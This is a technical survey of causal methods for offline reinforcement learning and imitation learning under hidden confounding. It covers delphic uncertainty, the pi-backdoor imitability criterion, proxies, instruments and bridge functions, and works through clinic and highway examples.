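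Six clinicians compared treatments for 45 simulated patient histories, one chosen by behavioural cloning and the other by a delphic offline reinforcement learning policy, without knowing which was which. They tended to prefer the delphic policy when much of the patient's background was hidden, and the cloned policy when they could see more of it. The delphic policy departed most from the real doctors for very ill patients, to whom it gave less fluid and fewer vasopressors. One clinician said that they too would probably be more conservative without background information. This supports the view that the policy was sensibly cautious, but the clinicians were judging expected outcomes, and nobody observed what the treatments would have done.

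### Do the trained models cover the compatible worlds?

The method depends on how well its models sample the worlds compatible with the log. If all the models represent similar worlds, D will be small and the learner's uncertainty will be low, even if the log is also compatible with very different worlds. Pace and colleagues say that how best to approximate the set of compatible worlds is an open question. In the sepsis simulator, they found that about ten models were enough for the estimate to stabilise. Adding more models of the same kind would therefore change the estimate little, but other kinds of model might represent worlds that none of these ten can.

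Varying the latent code's prior variance and dimension adds less variety to the ensemble than it might seem. A code with prior variance 0.01 carries the same information as one with variance 1, since a network can multiply it by ten. A 16-dimensional code can represent everything a one-dimensional code can. These settings affect which model training produces, but they mostly don't express different beliefs about the doctors or the patients.

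Some compatible worlds may also score higher than others on the training objective. In the one-visit clinic, a model that doesn't use its code can fit the log as well as any model can, and its KL penalty is zero. If α is 1 and β is at least 1, no other model can score higher, so every model in the ensemble may end up representing the world without confounding. The measured delphic uncertainty would then be close to zero, even though the treatment's apparent effect in the log is 40 percentage points too high.

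If β is well below 1, the model can instead score higher by copying each patient's treatment and outcome into the code. Given the code, the doctors' choices then appear almost certain, and the model's predictions for the other treatment are guesses. These guesses may differ widely between models, but the differences come from the networks and are weak evidence of how doctors might have chosen. Pace and colleagues suggest choosing α and β by how well the model predicts validation data, but this test can't distinguish between worlds that fit the log equally well.

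The penalty strength λ raises a similar problem. They tried four values between 0.001 and 1 and kept the policy that scored best in an off-policy evaluation. An analyst without data on the hidden variable would have to make that choice using an evaluation that the confounder can bias.

Delphic uncertainty also depends on how much weight each world gets. In the clinic, D is 0.04 × q(1 − q), where q is the share of models that represent the true world, so D falls from 0.01 when the models are evenly split to about 0.002 when only one in twenty represents the true world. Pace and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs less expert input than setting a sensitivity parameter, a limit on how strongly the confounder influenced the logged actions. But the ensemble still needs assumptions to choose among worlds that fit the log equally well, and these are harder to question. A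 doctor can say whether frailty might plausibly make colleagues nine times less likely to treat, but has no basis for judging the prior variance of a hidden code.

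## Causal graphs that say when an expert can be imitated

A latent-variable model requires assumptions about how the hidden variable behaves, which are hard to check when nobody recorded it. A causal graph requires fewer assumptions because it only lists which variables directly influence which. In imitation learning, the graph can be enough to determine whether copying an expert is safe, even though the log contains no rewards.

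### A tail light missing from the log

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) uses the example of drones that film cars on a highway. A learner wants to copy how a driver accelerates. The drones' log contains the positions and speeds of the driver's car and the car in front, but not the front car's tail light, which the driver could see and took into account.

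To show how much this can cost, they reduce each variable to 0 or 1:

- Z (positions and speeds) and U (an unrecorded factor) are independent fair coin flips.
- L = Z ⊕ U is the tail light.
- X = Z ⊕ ¬L is the driver's action.
- Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L is the reward, which the log also omits.

The sign ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1. There are four equally likely cases:

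| Z | U | Tail light L | Driver's action X | Reward Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The driver always gets a reward of 1. In the log, the action is 1 half of the time whatever Z is, so a perfect clone of the driver chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is X ⊕ Z ⊕ L. Since L = Z ⊕ U, the two Zs cancel and leave X ⊕ U. The learner has no information about U, so its reward averages 0.5. The same is true of any other rule based on Z, and a longer log would not change this.

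### Open and blocked paths

We can settle this case with the equations, but a real learner doesn't have them. It can instead apply a rule called d-separation (the d stands for "directional") to a graph to work out which variables carry information about which others. The rule depends on three patterns in the graph.

- In a chain, such as front driver brakes → tail light → our driver brakes, the first variable tells us nothing more about the last once we know the middle one.
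- In a fork, such as our driver brakes ← tail light → car on the left brakes, the two outer variables are associated because they share a cause. They are independent once we know the cause.
- In a collider, such as tail light → car on the left brakes ← weather, the two causes are unrelated to begin with. But if we know that the car on the left braked while the light was off, bad weather becomes a likely explanation. Knowing the middle variable therefore creates an association.

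Knowing the middle variable of a chain or a fork blocks the path there, while knowing a collider, or anything it influences, opens the path. A set of variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given that set, for any equations consistent with the graph.

### The π-backdoor criterion

Zhang and colleagues turn this rule into a test for imitation. The imitator's inputs, z, are chosen from the recorded variables that it may use and that the action does not influence. Removing every arrow out of the action leaves only the back-door paths between the action and the reward. The set z satisfies the π-backdoor criterion if it d-separates the action from the reward in this reduced graph.

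Their main theorem is that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists. The imitator then copies the expert's choices given those inputs and ignores everything else:

π(x | z) = P(x | z)

The highway example fails the test because of the path action ← tail light → reward. Only the tail light could block this path, and it isn't in the log. If the tail light had no arrow to the reward, positions and speeds would pass the test and cloning would be safe.

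One half of the proof is short. If z passes the test, the expert's rewards have the distribution

P(y) = Σ P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | do(x), z), summed over x and z

Only the middle factor depends on who is acting, so an imitator that uses the expert's P(x | z) gets the same distribution of rewards.

For the other half, Zhang and colleagues show how to build a world in which every imitator fails. If no set passes, an open path through hidden variables connects the action to the reward. They make each hidden variable on that path a fair coin and each other variable the exclusive-or of its inputs. Every coin reaches the reward by exactly two routes and cancels out, so the expert's reward never varies. When an imitator takes over, one of the coins reaches the reward by only one route, and nothing the imitator sees gives any information about that coin, so the reward becomes a coin flip. The highway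 equations work this way, since U reaches the reward both through the tail light and through the driver's action.

"Not imitable" therefore means that imitation fails in at least one world with this graph. The clinic with the missing health column fails the criterion, for example, yet treating a random half of the patients happened to match the doctors' recovery rate. The criterion also doesn't account for how much a long history may reveal about the hidden variable, so an imitator with a memory can succeed even when the criterion isn't met.

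### Choosing what the imitator should look at

An imitator may need different inputs from the ones the expert used. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns, which a self-driving car without a microphone can't hear. If its cameras show the cars in front, behind and to the side, it can work out what the driver would have done, because those cars determine the horns. In the paper's equations, it then gets a reward of 1, as the driver does, but no policy can get more than 0.5 without the side camera.

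Extra inputs can also do harm. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the tail light L affects the driver but not the reward, while the weather U affects the reward but not the driver. L and U are each 1 with probability 0.62. The driver's action is X = L and the reward is Y = X ⊕ U. The log also records whether the car on the left brakes, which is a collider because the car brakes only when L and U are both 1.

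An imitator that ignores the car on the left matches the driver, choosing action 1 in 62% of cases and earning 0.472. An imitator that copies the driver's choices separately for each state of that car earns only 0.292. When the car on the left does not brake, the driver chooses action 1 in 38% of cases, and never when U is 1. The driver ignores the weather, so this pattern is a side effect of selecting those cases, but it raises the driver's reward in them to 0.76. The second imitator also chooses action 1 in 38% of those cases, but without regard to the weather, so it earns 0.47.

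A repeat of this test used real car speeds from highD, a dataset of drone recordings. The error here is the sum of the absolute differences between the imitator's and the expert's reward probabilities. The error was 0.0018 for an imitator that used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 for one that also used the braking of the car on the left. The light, the weather and the reward were still artificial, and an automated search had picked the probabilities to make using the left car's braking as harmful as possible.

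### Imitable and identifiable are different properties

An expert can be imitable even when the effects of actions are not identifiable, and identifiable effects do not guarantee that the expert is imitable. Zhang and colleagues show this with two small graphs.

The first graph is action → W → reward, with no unobserved confounder affecting the action. The expert can be imitated, because a learner that chooses each action as often as the expert did will get the same results. But the reward a policy would get is not identifiable, because the log contains no rewards.

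The second graph adds a hidden variable U that influences both the action and the reward, and this time the log includes the reward. The intermediate variable W makes the expected reward of any policy identifiable, but the expert is still not imitable. Suppose that X = U, W = X and Y = U ⊕ ¬W. The expert always earns 1, while every imitator earns 0.5 on average. An analyst could use this log to calculate exactly how far each policy falls short of the expert.

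### Using the probabilities in the log

The criterion uses only the graph, so it has to account for every causal model that the graph permits. The log rules out many of those models. Zhang and colleagues call an expert "practically imitable" if some policy matches the expert in every model that fits both the graph and the recorded probabilities.

They return to the second graph with different equations: X = A ⊕ B, W = X ⊕ C and Y = W ⊕ B. The hidden variables A and B are 1 with probability 0.9, and C is 1 with probability 0.1. The expert chooses action 0 in 82% of cases and earns 0.82 on average. From the log, a learner can calculate that always choosing action 0 would also earn 0.82, while always choosing action 1 would earn 0.18. The learner can therefore match the expert by always choosing action 0. A clone that copies the expert's action frequencies, choosing action 0 in 82% of cases,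 earns only 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.70.

With other probabilities, the imitator has to mix actions. If A is 1 with probability 0.7, the expert's average reward is 0.66, and the imitator should choose action 0 in 75% of cases. (The paper's footnote attributes this 75% to a change in C, apparently by mistake.) With two actions, a matching policy exists only if the expert's average reward lies between the average rewards of the two actions.

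This calculation uses recorded rewards, which imitators usually lack. An imitation surrogate can take their place. It is a recorded variable S that carries the action's entire influence on the reward, so that once S is known, it no longer matters which action led to it or who chose that action. In a clinic, blood pressure an hour after treatment would be a surrogate if the treatment and the patient's frailty affected recovery only through it. The reward under a policy is then

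P(y | do(π)) = Σₛ P(y | s) · P(s | do(π))

The learner doesn't need to know P(y | s). If its policy reproduces the expert's distribution of S, the rewards will match too. For two actions and a yes-or-no surrogate, it should choose action 1 with probability

[P(s) − P(s | do(0))] / [P(s | do(1)) − P(s | do(0))]

provided that this lies between 0 and 1 and the log determines the effects of both actions on S. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for a suitable surrogate. It also tries policies with fewer inputs, because ignoring a collider can make an effect identifiable. Any policy it returns is guaranteed to match the expert, but the search may also end without an answer.

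They tested the method on 100,000 random models with yes-or-no variables, an intermediate variable and a surrogate. About half the models had a matching policy even though the graph failed the π-backdoor criterion. The average error was 0.0016 for their method and 0.0147 for plain cloning. Cloning was therefore biased, but the bias was small in a typical random model.

In a harder version, images of handwritten digits replaced the intermediate variable, and neural networks learned a model of the whole graph. The error was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for cloning. These figures leave out 3 of the 16 runs, in which training collapsed.

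### Several decisions in a row

When an imitator makes several decisions, using an input that is safe for one of them can make imitation fail over the whole sequence. Kumor and colleagues give a graph where this happens, which two visits to a clinic can illustrate.

On the first visit, a doctor senses whether a patient needs a high or a low dose, prescribes it and writes it in the chart. A blood test then shows which dose the patient needs, but on the second visit a colleague prescribes the dose in the chart without looking at the test. The first dose has no effect except that the colleague repeats it. The patient recovers if the second dose is right, so every patient of these doctors recovers.

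An imitator has to guess the first dose. If it made only the second decision, it could safely use either the chart or the blood test, since both predict the colleague's choice perfectly. But when it makes both decisions, the chart contains its guess. If it follows the chart, half of the patients get the wrong dose, which is self-delusion again. If it follows the blood test, everyone recovers. If it uses both, it has nothing to learn from for the half of patients whose chart and test disagree, because the log contains no such case.

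The sequential π-backdoor criterion takes this into account. For each decision, the user picks inputs that are available by then and redraws the graph so that the imitator's rules govern all later decisions. The decision must then meet one of two conditions:

1. Its inputs d-separate the action from the reward, once the arrows that leave the action are gone.
2. The action no longer influences the reward at all.

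In the clinic, the first dose fails the first condition because the doctor's impression is hidden. It meets the second condition if the doctor bases the later decision only on the blood test, which corrects any earlier mistake. If the test result arrived after the second visit, the doctors would not be imitable.

Kumor and colleagues prove that this criterion, too, is necessary and sufficient. Trying every combination of inputs would take exponential time, so their algorithm works backwards from the last decision. It looks for inputs that separate as many earlier variables as possible from the reward.

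An older back-door rule for sequences of actions identifies what a fixed sequence would earn when the log includes rewards, but satisfying it does not guarantee that an expert can be imitated. In a counterexample with two hidden coins, U₁ and U₂, the expert plays X₁ = U₁, then observes Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂ and plays X₂ = Z. The reward is ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂), which is always 1 for the expert. The graph satisfies the older rule, but an imitator that can't see U₁ earns 0.5 on average whatever it does.

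The experiments compared four ways of choosing inputs on four graphs, with 10,000 random models for each. The table gives the average gap between the expert's reward and the imitator's.

| What the graph illustrates | Sequential criterion | Each action tested separately | Only recorded variables the expert used | Everything recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input does harm | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
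| The imitator needs an input the expert ignored | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| The second action can repair the first | 0.04% | "Not imitable" | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| No policy is guaranteed to match | "Not imitable" | "Not imitable" | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Gaps of about 0.04% are sampling error. Only the sequential criterion gave the right answer for all four graphs, but the wrong choices reduced performance by less than a third of a percentage point on average. The theorems concern the worst case, and the graph alone isn't enough to tell whether a particular problem is close to it.

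Long episodes are harder to handle in practice because the set of inputs grows with every step. Tagor and colleagues solve the criterion for a short stretch of k + 1 steps and reuse the result throughout the episode. This is valid if no influence, hidden or observed, spans more than k steps and the graph has the same form at every step. A confounder that stays fixed for the whole episode violates the first condition because it links every step to all the others. In their large maze, history windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, while most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

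The compass was the input to avoid in that maze. It was a collider because its reading depended on both the wind and the robot's orientation. Every method that used the compass had a success rate of 0%, compared with 58.9% for the best method that ignored it and 55.9% for the expert. However, the wind in this test followed a different distribution than in training. Under the training wind, methods that used the compass did about as well as the others, and sometimes better.

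The maze result is therefore good evidence against relying on a compass when the wind may change. It is weaker evidence for the criterion, which concerns inputs that can lower reward even when nothing changes, like the braking of the car on the left. The criterion also did not guarantee success for any of these learners, because the robot's orientation was hidden from all of them.

### Arrows that disappear in some contexts

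An ordinary causal graph needs an arrow from one variable to another if the first influences the second, even if only in some situations. In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) consider a driver who responds to a speed limit that the log omits. In heavy traffic, the limit doesn't affect the driver's speed. They represent this context-specific independence by labelling the arrow from the limit to the driver's action as absent in heavy traffic.

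With the label, copying the driver is safe in heavy traffic. The problem as a whole is still not imitable, because it would have to be imitable in every context and it is not on the open road. Labels help most when a different arrow disappears in each context. If, on the open road, the limit affected the driver but not the reward, the driver would be imitable everywhere, and the imitator would use a separate policy for each kind of traffic. Checking each context gives an exact answer if only other context variables influence the context variables. Otherwise, a problem may pass the check in every context and still not be imitable.

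Labels make the question harder to compute. Without them, a single d-separation test is enough. It uses the set of all permitted inputs that influence the action or the reward, directly or indirectly, and if any set works, this one does. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that the problem with labels is NP-hard. In random graphs with a sixth of the variables hidden, they found that three context variables among hundreds could considerably raise the share of imitable problems. However, labels were plentiful in those graphs because they were drawn with probability 1/2.

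Contexts can also make a surrogate usable. In another of their examples, a company sets prices in response to demand, which the log omits, and wants an imitator to match its profits. Sales are a surrogate for profit, but demand confounds the effect of price on sales. In a recession, the company sets prices regardless of demand, so the recession records show that effect. The graph has no arrow from the state of the economy to sales, so the same effect applies in a boom. In a simulation of a more complex version, the expert earned 1.367 and their method 1.358, while two simple clones earned 1.194 and 1.193.

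### What the user has to get right

All of these guarantees depend on the user supplying a correct graph, and every missing arrow is an assumption. In the highway example, if the user mistakenly leaves out the arrow from the tail light to the reward, positions and speeds pass the test, and the clone may earn 0.5 instead of the expected 1. The user can't detect this mistake from the log, because it contains only positions, speeds and actions, which look like two unrelated coin flips whether or not the arrow exists.

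Adding an unnecessary arrow is safer than omitting a real one. An extra arrow can open paths but never block them, so inputs that pass the test with it also pass without it. However, the extra arrow can make an imitable expert appear not to be. A cautious user would therefore draw every arrow they can't rule out. But if a hidden variable might directly influence both the action and the reward, drawing those arrows means that no set of inputs passes. To show that the expert can be imitated, someone who knows the subject has to justify each missing arrow. In the clinic, for example, a doctor would have to explain why frailty could affect recovery only through blood pressure.

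Kumor and colleagues call this kind of knowledge a fundamental requirement for any agent that faces hidden variables. Existing methods can learn part of this knowledge, some context-specific independences, from a log. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) models which parts of a robot's observations influence its action, but assumes that the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent, which rules out hidden confounders. Shao and colleagues use the history as an instrument, so they don't need a full graph, but must make assumptions about the noise.

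The most recent work in this line still starts from a given graph. This includes the maze experiments and another approach that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, in which the user also knows something about the form of the reward function. With that knowledge, inverse reinforcement learning can find a policy that does better than the expert rather than only matching it.

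## Proxies, instruments and mediators that recover the effect of an action

The clinic's log has no health column, but other columns may help correct for this. A nurse may have noted how each patient looked, or a reminder on the doctor's screen may have made treatment more likely for some patients. With a suitable extra variable, an analyst can work out a treatment's effect from averages in the log, without the full model of the hidden variable that latent-variable methods fit.

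A proxy carries information about the confounder. An instrument affects the action, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the action. A mediator lies on the causal path from the action to the outcome. Each can be used to recover the action's effect only under certain assumptions, and the logged data are enough to test only some of these.

### Two imperfect measures of health

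Suppose the clinic's log has two more columns. Z is a nurse's note on whether the patient looks well, which the doctors may read before they decide. W is the result of a blood sample that the clinic takes on arrival but analyses only after treatment. Each is right about the patient's health 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

Back-door adjustment with these two columns in place of health gives a recovery rate of 0.57 for treating everyone and 0.43 for treating no one. These estimates are closer to the truth than 0.65 and 0.35, but they still rank the two policies in the wrong order, because among patients with the same note and blood result, the treated ones are still healthier on average.

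A better method starts from how the two proxies vary together. For a thousand typical patients, the log contains these counts:

| Treatment | Nurse's note | Patients | Good blood result | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Good | 370 | 290 | 254 |
| Yes | Bad | 130 | 80 | 71 |
| No | Good | 130 | 50 | 59 |
| No | Bad | 370 | 80 | 116 |

Among treated patients with a good note, 78% have a good blood result and 69% recover. Among treated patients with a bad note, the figures are 62% and 55%. The recovery rate therefore rises by about 0.83 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of good blood results. That share is 50% in the whole clinic, and extending the line down to 50% gives a recovery rate of 45%, the correct figure for treating everyone. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 55%.

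In matrix form, the calculation is

P(y | do(a)) = P(y | a, Z) · P(W | a, Z)⁻¹ · P(W)

Here P(y | a, Z) is a row of recovery rates, one for each value of the note. P(W | a, Z) is a table of blood result frequencies, with one column for each value of the note, and P(W) is a column of their overall frequencies. The formula comes from *Identifying Causal Effects with Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018).

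To derive it, we need two assumptions. Once we know the treatment and the patient's health, the note must tell us nothing more about recovery. And once we know health, the blood result must be unrelated to both the treatment and the note. These give

P(y | a, Z) = P(y | a, U) · P(U | a, Z)

P(W | a, Z) = P(W | U) · P(U | a, Z)

Multiplying the first line by the inverse of the second cancels P(U | a, Z) and leaves P(y | a, U) · P(W | U)⁻¹. The overall frequencies are P(W) = P(W | U) · P(U), so multiplying by them cancels P(W | U) and leaves P(y | a, U) · P(U). This is the back-door formula the analyst would use if the log included the health column. Since the log contains everything on the right-hand side of the original formula, the analyst doesn't need to know that the proxies are right 80% of the time.

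The note may influence the treatment but must not directly influence recovery. The blood result may be related to recovery, but the treatment must not affect it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) suggest that W could be the choice of hospital, information that privacy rules keep out of the decision, or a result that arrives only after treatment.

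An analyst can check from the log whether the two proxies are associated among patients who received the same treatment. If they are not, the table of blood results has no inverse and the method fails visibly. But the analyst can't tell from the log whether the note affects recovery directly. Suppose nurses give more attention to patients they think will do well, which raises those patients' recovery rate by 5 percentage points. The formula would then put the treatment's effect at −0.22 instead of −0.10. The analyst would not notice the error, because the note has only two grades, and a line can always pass through two points. A note with three grades would give a third point, and if that point were off the line, some assumption would have to be false.

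### Bridge functions

The first two factors of the formula, multiplied together, give one number for each blood result. For treated patients they are 0.867 for a good result and 0.033 for a bad one. These are the values of a bridge function h(w, a), which satisfies

E[h(W, a) | a, z] = E[Y | a, z] for every value z of the note

The effect of an action then follows by averaging h over all patients:

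E[Y | do(a)] = Σ h(w, a) · P(w), summed over the values of w

The bridge function h exaggerates the difference between good and bad blood results to make up for the test's errors, so its values aren't recovery rates. Its value for a treated patient with a good result is 0.867, but 69% of such patients recover. Of the patients in good health, 80% have a good result and 20% a bad one, so the average of h among them is 0.8 × 0.867 + 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.70, which is their true recovery rate under treatment. For patients in bad health the average is 0.20, which is also correct.

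When the variables are continuous, there is no small table to invert. The analyst then searches for a function h whose errors average to zero for every value of Z. Liao and colleagues turn this into a contest between h and a test function θ:

minimise over h the maximum over θ of E[(h(W, A) − Y) · θ(Z, A)] − ½ · E[θ(Z, A)²]

For a given h, the best θ is the average error of h at each value of Z and A. The maximum is therefore half the mean of the squares of those average errors, and it is zero only when h satisfies the bridge equation.

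h gives the right answer only if the proxies distinguish every relevant level of the hidden variable. The general form of this condition, called completeness, requires that any function of the hidden variable that averages to zero for every value of Z, given the action, is zero everywhere. Completeness replaces the requirement that a matrix be invertible.

The proxy method can fail without any sign in the log, because health wasn't recorded and the analyst can't check how many levels it has. If it had three levels with different recovery rates, a yes-or-no note couldn't separate them. The table of blood results would usually still have an inverse, so the analyst would get an answer, but it could be wrong.

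Proxies that barely satisfy the condition make the estimate noisy, because the method divides by the difference in blood results between patients with good and bad notes. When both proxies are right 80% of the time, that difference is 0.168 among treated patients, with a standard error of 0.048 in a log with 500 of them. When both are right only 55% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.0036 while the standard error hardly changes, leaving it twelve times as large as the difference. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the difference would take about 4,000 treated patients in the first case and 7.6 million in the second.

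### Proxies in a sequence of decisions

When the data are sequences, the log often contains a proxy already. If each patient visits twice and their health stays fixed, the first visit's treatment is a proxy for health at the second visit, and it indicates that health correctly 90% of the time. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and Mannor, 2020) extends the matrix formula to sequences by using observations from different times as the proxies.

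Bennett and Kallus later developed bridge functions for sequences, an approach called proximal reinforcement learning. As Li and colleagues describe that work, it mainly covers small sets of possible actions and assumes that the behaviour policy depends only on the hidden state. Doctors usually respond to both recorded test results and their private impressions, so Li and colleagues let the behaviour policy depend on both recorded observations and the hidden state. They also allow continuous actions, such as a dose. Dividing doses into a few wide bands introduces bias, while using many narrow bands leaves too few records in each.

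Their method needs a recorded proxy Wₜ at every step. The previous state and action serve as the other proxy. With s for the recorded state, the main equation is

E[Q(sₜ, Wₜ, aₜ) − rₜ − γ · V(sₜ₊₁, Wₜ₊₁) | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ] = 0

where V(s, W) is the average of Q(s, W, a) over the actions that the new policy would choose in state s. With a single decision, γ is zero and this is the clinic's bridge equation again. With many decisions, it resembles the usual equation for the value of an action, except that Q is now a bridge function. Several functions may solve it, but Li and colleagues prove that they all give the same value for the policy, which is the average of V(s₀, W₀) over the starting states.

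Training Q against a test function can be unstable. Li and colleagues avoid this by taking the test functions from a family for which the best one has an exact formula, so they only have to fit Q. They then adjust the policy step by step to raise its estimated value. The learned policy uses only the recorded state, so an agent following it doesn't need the proxies.

The previous action can serve as a proxy only if it does not directly affect the current reward. A drug that stays in the body until the next visit would violate this condition. Including the amount left in the body in the hidden state restores the condition, but the proxies must then distinguish drug levels as well as health, which makes completeness harder to satisfy.

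Completeness also requires the past to be informative about the present, so this proxy fails if the confounder is redrawn at every step, however long the log is.

The choice of W raises similar doubts. Li and colleagues apply their method to the German Family Panel, a survey of couples and families, to find strategies that improve long-term satisfaction with a relationship. They suggest time spent with the family as the action, and housing, working environment and education as possible sources of W. But a demanding job directly limits the time someone can spend at home. Working environment is therefore a valid W only if the recorded and hidden states already account for that link, which can't be tested with the survey data.

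### A comparison in which only one policy had the proxy

da Costa Cunha and colleagues, in their survey of December 2025, tested a simpler use of proxies. They simulated three one-step tasks: choosing a drug dose, setting a price and bidding for advertisements. In the dosing task, each patient has a hidden sensitivity between 0 and 1, and the best dose is one minus that sensitivity. The doctors in the log acted on a biased estimate of it. The log also contains an unbiased proxy, equal to the true value plus a small random error.

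| Mean reward | "Causal" policy | Standard policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.703 | 0.431 |
| Price | 0.682 | 0.414 |
| Advertising bid | 0.752 | 0.452 |
| Average | 0.712 | 0.432 |

The causal policy's estimates of what policies would earn were also more accurate, with an average error of about 0.20 compared with 0.39. da Costa Cunha and colleagues conclude that conditioning on a proxy successfully addresses hidden confounding.

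However, only the causal policy received the proxy. The standard policy had to give every patient the same dose, regardless of sensitivity, and would have done badly even if it had known every dose's effect perfectly. A fair comparison would give both policies the proxy and apply a causal correction to only one. As it stands, the experiment shows that it helps to know roughly how sensitive a patient is.

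The correction treats the proxy as if it were the confounder. This works tolerably when the proxy's typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the clinic, the same approach still recommended the harmful treatment when the proxies were right 80% of the time. Even in these tasks, the causal method's estimates correlated with the true values at only about 0.17.

### A reminder that shifts the doctors' decisions

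An instrument avoids the need to measure health. Suppose the clinic's software picks half of the patients at random and shows their doctors a reminder about the treatment.

| | Reminder | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, among patients in good health | 95% | 85% |
| Treated, among patients in bad health | 15% | 5% |
| Treated, all patients | 55% | 45% |
| Recovered, all patients | 49.5% | 50.5% |

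The log contains only the last two rows. Because the software assigned reminders at random, the two groups of patients are equally healthy on average, so any difference in recovery comes from the reminder. If the reminder affects recovery only by changing the treatment, then 10 extra treatments per hundred patients result in 1 fewer recovery, and the effect of treatment is −0.01 / 0.10 = −0.10.

The usual procedure is two-stage regression. The first stage predicts treatment from the instrument, which gives 0.55 and 0.45. The second stage regresses recovery on those predictions instead of on the actual treatments. The predictions vary only with the reminder, so they are unrelated to health. We can get the same answer in one step by looking for a function h(a) that satisfies

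E[Y − h(A) | Z] = 0

where Z is now the reminder. This gives two equations, 0.55 · h(1) + 0.45 · h(0) = 0.495 and 0.45 · h(1) + 0.55 · h(0) = 0.505, and the solution is h(1) = 0.45 and h(0) = 0.55. It has the same form as the bridge equation for proxies, so the same minimax method can solve it when the variables are continuous.

The answer is right for the whole clinic because the treatment harms both health groups equally. Suppose instead that the treatment raised recovery by 0.1 for patients in good health and lowered it by 0.3 for those in bad health, an average effect of −0.1. If the reminder changed decisions only for patients in good health, the calculation would give +0.1, which is the effect on the patients whose treatment the reminder changed but has the wrong sign for the clinic as a whole.

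Liao and colleagues assume that the reward is a function of the recorded variables plus a separate contribution from the hidden ones. A patient's unrecorded health can then affect the chance of recovery, but not how much the treatment helps. If the log has only a single yes-or-no instrument, it can't be used to test this assumption.

The log shows whether the instrument shifts the action, because it records treatment rates with and without the reminder. A weak shift makes the estimate imprecise. With 1,000 patients, the difference in recovery rates has a standard error of about 0.032. Dividing by the 0.10 shift in the treatment rate gives the estimated effect a standard error of 0.32, three times the size of the effect itself. Reducing that standard error to 0.02 would take about 250,000 patients.

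A weak instrument also magnifies small violations of the assumption that it affects recovery only through the treatment. Suppose the reminder also prompted some doctors to order an extra test. If the test raised that group's recovery rate by one percentage point, the two groups' rates would be equal and the treatment would appear harmless. If it raised the rate by two points, the treatment would appear to help. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the log. The instrument must also be independent of health, which the software's random choice ensures here. When an instrument arises by accident, such as which doctor was on duty, the analyst can compare the two groups only on recorded characteristics.

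### Instruments at every step

Extending this to a sequence requires a new instrument in the log at each step. In the clinic, the software would have to make a new decision at every visit about whether to show the reminder. Liao and colleagues take this setting from two earlier papers, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) and *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2024).

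At each step, the learner solves one equation for the average reward and one for the average next state. Leaving out a further variable that Liao and colleagues use to combine datasets, these are

E[rₜ − f(sₜ, aₜ) | sₜ, Zₜ] = 0

E[sₜ₊₁ − g(sₜ, aₜ) | sₜ, Zₜ] = 0

The functions f and g describe what happens when an agent sets the action, so the learner can use them in value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At each step, it finds the action in each state with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later value, and records that sum as the value of the state.

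Comparing treatments requires the whole distribution of the next state, not only its average. A treatment that leaves every patient with normal glucose is better than one that leaves half with dangerously low and half with dangerously high glucose, even if the averages are the same. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the next state follows a normal distribution around its average. Analysts can check whether the spread looks roughly normal in the logged states, but those states resulted from the doctors' choices, not the new policy's.

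The instruments must also satisfy a completeness condition, which here involves only recorded variables. For example, with four treatments, a reminder that is either on or off would give only two equations for four unknowns in each state, so the condition would fail. An analyst can check the condition from the log when the actions and instruments take a few values. When they are continuous, the condition covers infinitely many functions, and no finite log can confirm it.

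Working backwards from state to state also requires the recorded state to summarise everything about the past that matters for the future. This requirement is met if the confounder is redrawn at every step, as Li and colleagues say it is in the setting of Fu, Qi and colleagues. The Markov assumption of Liao and colleagues, as written, would allow the hidden variable to carry over from one step to the next. If it does carry over, the step-by-step averages can give the wrong value for a policy, as they did for patients who always or never respond to a drug.

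### Past states as instruments in imitation

An imitator has no rewards to correct, but hidden noise can still distort its estimate of the expert's policy. In the airline example of Shao and colleagues, the imitator should infer seasonal demand from history, because the staff considered it when making decisions, and filter out the fluctuating costs, which they did not consider.

Noise can mislead a clone even when there is no hidden demand. Suppose staff set the price at half of a recorded market index, and the week's cost shock is then added. The index is the sum of last week's shock and a component settled two weeks ago, which have equal variance. Shocks in neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, while shocks two weeks apart are independent. A clone that regresses price on the index learns a coefficient of 0.75 instead of 0.5, because a high index tends to coincide with a high cost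 shock this week. The older component is a valid instrument because it moves the index but is unrelated to this week's shock. Using it recovers the correct coefficient of 0.5.

Shao and colleagues generalise this by using the whole history up to k steps ago, hₜ₋ₖ, as the instrument, where k is the gap after which the noise is independent. Their learner looks for a policy π that satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

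where hₜ is the full history. The method first trains a model to generate the last k steps from the older history, then fits the policy to the generated data. The policy can still use the full history to infer demand.

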